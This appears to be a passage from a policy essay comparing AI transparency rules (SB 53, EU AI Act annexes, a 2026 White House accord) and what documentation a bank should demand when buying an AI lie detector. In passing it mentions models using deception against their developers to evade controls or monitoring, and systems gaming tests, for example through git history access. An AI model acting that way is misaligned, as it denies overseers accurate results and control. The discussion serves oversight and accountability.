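California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a report with the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use, and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to disclose the labelling rule, the training objective or the error rates that a deployer would need.

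SB 53 does cover one narrow kind of deception. A developer must report certain critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, including a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happened outside a test designed to elicit it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The bank assistant's silence about a yearly fee falls far short of this threshold.

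The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could apply to a claim such as "the model cannot evade its monitors", but not to most ordinary advertising, where general consumer-protection law is more relevant, as in the FTC's order against Workado.

At the end of September 2026, six large AI and technology companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for the controls and board reviews will follow in January, and Reuters gives the deadline for the minimum standards as 31 January 2027.

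The quality of the audits will depend on those standards and on who checks the auditors. Desai (2026) raises the second problem in *Schellman CEO*. Her concern is reasonable, though she has a commercial interest because her company sells AI audits. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. So far, the accord's reported contents cover checks on the companies, not documents for their customers.

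The table compares what each instrument requires.

| Instrument | Definitions and labels | Test conditions | Training objective | Known gaming | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027) | Metrics, but no labelling rule | Partly | No | Only if it could affect the stated accuracy or create certain risks | Deployer |
| AI Act, Annex IV (from December 2027) | Yes, where relevant | Yes | Yes | Not by name | Authorities and notified bodies |
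| AI Act, Annex XII | No | Only information about the data | No | No | Downstream providers |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Evaluation criteria, for systemic-risk models | For systemic-risk models | Yes | Not by name | Authorities, on request |
| SB 53 | No | Summaries for catastrophic risks | No | Some serious incidents, reported to the state | Mostly the public |
| White House accord | Not in reported terms | Depends on the coming standards | Not in reported terms | Not in reported terms | Unclear |

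None of these instruments has a specific entry for gaming. The two EU annexes that require developers to document the optimisation target come closest, but neither requires them to share it with deployers.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the broadest measurement of what developers choose to publish. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they build their main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had added indicators and companies since the previous edition, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that each company became more secretive.

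In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the index, each indicator has a question, a rule for awarding the point and an example of a good answer. The first 20 indicators concern training data, and Google got 5 of those points. It lost the first point partly because its description of how it acquires data included the words "for example", so readers couldn't tell whether the list was complete. It also got no point for the instructions it gives to people who produce training data, which for a lie detector would contain the definition of a lie.

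A company can earn the index's point on data workers' pay and protections by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are. This rule would work well in claim records because it rewards an honest "unknown" over vague text. But the total score doesn't measure how useful the documentation is to deployers, since a company gets as much credit for naming its web crawler as for a disclosure that might help the bank predict a failure.

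Developers sometimes release a model without its model card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that this appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at later international meetings. At the White House, Google had agreed to publish reports on its most powerful new models, including safety evaluations and "significant limitations in performance". Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. It published a short one the following week.

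Nolan and Kahn also mention that OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and that critics considered Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. A late card can still help a regulator or researcher, but it is much less useful to a company that has to decide during launch week whether to switch models.

The 2026 evidence concerns test results more than whole companies, so the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found in published results can't be compared with the index's average to establish a trend. Some developers also publish more than any of these laws requires. Google's account of the penalty that reached its model's reasoning, for example, gave outsiders the kind of information about training that Annex XII leaves out.

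### Whether anyone reads it

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of model cards, analysed the contents of 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty. The limitations and evaluation sections are among the most important for predicting failures.

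The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a poor card or none. Downloads of those models then tended to rise moderately, which suggests people noticed the cards but doesn't show they chose better models. A card that honestly describes a model's failures should sometimes reduce downloads, because some readers will learn that the model is wrong for them.

Few experiments have tested whether documentation changes what people predict or decide. In one, Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), 23 engineers thought aloud while using a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who also had a datasheet describing the data consulted it and mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. The sample was small, and engineers who notice a problem may still use the data.

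Singer and Jenness's driving study is in some ways closer to what a deployer needs to know, because its training materials changed people's predictions of what a car would do. However, those materials were introductions for ordinary drivers, not technical records for professional buyers. Mäder and Egyed's experiment with trace links is also encouraging but indirect evidence.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a claim record helps buyers predict what the lie detector will do. They could give half of a group of buyers the detector's brochure and the other half the brochure and its claim record. All the buyers would then predict how the detector would do on 20 kinds of conversation for which the researchers already had results. If the record didn't improve the predictions, it would need rewriting, however complete it was. The researchers could also ask the buyers whether they would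 still buy the detector and what threshold they would use.

The evidence that specialists act on documents is better. The AI Office asked for more after assessing what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, and METR publicly disputed part of Anthropic's risk report after reading a private version. These readers had expertise, time and some access to the developer, all of which a bank's purchasing department may lack.

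### Objections to disclosure

Trade secrecy is the objection to disclosure with the clearest legal backing, because Article 53 protects trade secrets in the information that developers must give downstream providers. The objection is reasonable for a training method that took years to develop. It is weaker for a false-alarm rate, a threshold or the definition of a lie, because customers need this information and competitors would gain little from it.

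When information really is sensitive, an auditor can read the full record in confidence and publish a conclusion. The Act already requires authorities to keep what they receive under Article 53 confidential. But confidential review limits what readers can check. After Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's study mostly have to trust METR's judgment. SB 53 usefully requires a company that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

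Another reason Google gives in the Stanford CRFM report is that details about training data could help attackers, who could plant harmful text on websites they know a developer uses. This is a good argument for withholding a list of sources, but it doesn't justify every omission. Google also declined to disclose the mix of languages in its training data, and gave no reason. Knowing the approximate share of Portuguese probably wouldn't help an attacker much, but a bank with Portuguese customers could use it.

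Publishing exactly how a system gamed a test may also teach other systems or their developers to use the same exploit. The developer can usually describe the type of weakness publicly, such as access to the git history, and share the working exploit only with auditors.

Cost is a more serious problem for small vendors, which is partly why the EU has a simplified form. The cost depends mostly on whether the vendor has to run new tests. Writing down the version, the labelling rule and the existing results should take days. Estimating a false-alarm rate could take weeks, but a vendor that can't afford this can enter "unknown" instead. Large developers have less excuse, since they have already run most of the tests.

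The complaint that documents are too long is also fair. Article 13 requires instructions to be both "concise" and "complete", which doesn't resolve the problem. A short summary linked to the full record helps, provided the summary includes the main limitation. Removing the details would make matters worse, because auditors would have nothing to check the summary against.

The most troubling objection is that documentation becomes box-ticking. A developer can fill in every item in Annex XII without reporting how well the model works, and companies could learn to score well on the transparency index without becoming more transparent. Regulators can make this less likely by checking a sample of entries against the underlying logs, and buyers can help by testing whether the record predicts results on their own data. But nobody has shown that such checks keep documentation useful over many years.

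These objections justify keeping some material confidential and making the public part short, but not withholding the definition, the test conditions or the error rates from a customer who will rely on them.

### What to put in the contract

The bank doesn't have to wait until 2027. Vendors that also sell high-risk systems in Europe will soon need files of the kind that Annex IV describes, so a request for the same items should cost them little. For the lie detector, the bank could ask for:

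- the exact version, and how it differs from the version in the tests;
- what the vendor rewarded in training, and who or what supplied the labels;
- the labelling instructions, in full;
- all test reports, including unfavorable ones, with hit rates and false-alarm rates at a stated threshold;
- the vendor's reasons for thinking that the test cases resemble the bank's conversations;
- any way in which the detector could have earned its score without detecting lies;
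- notice before each update, and time to repeat the local test.

Only the last two clearly go beyond Annex IV. The bank should also ask for the right to suspend payment if the detector performs much worse on the bank's own conversations than in the documented results. Otherwise, the vendor has little to lose by documenting optimistic results.

If the vendor refuses, citing secrecy, the bank can propose that an independent auditor read the material and answer a few written questions, such as "Did every lie in the test follow an instruction to lie?" The answer would reveal almost nothing about how the detector works, but it could determine whether the bank should buy it. If the vendor refuses that too, the bank should enter "unknown" in its own record and use the detector only in ways it can test itself.
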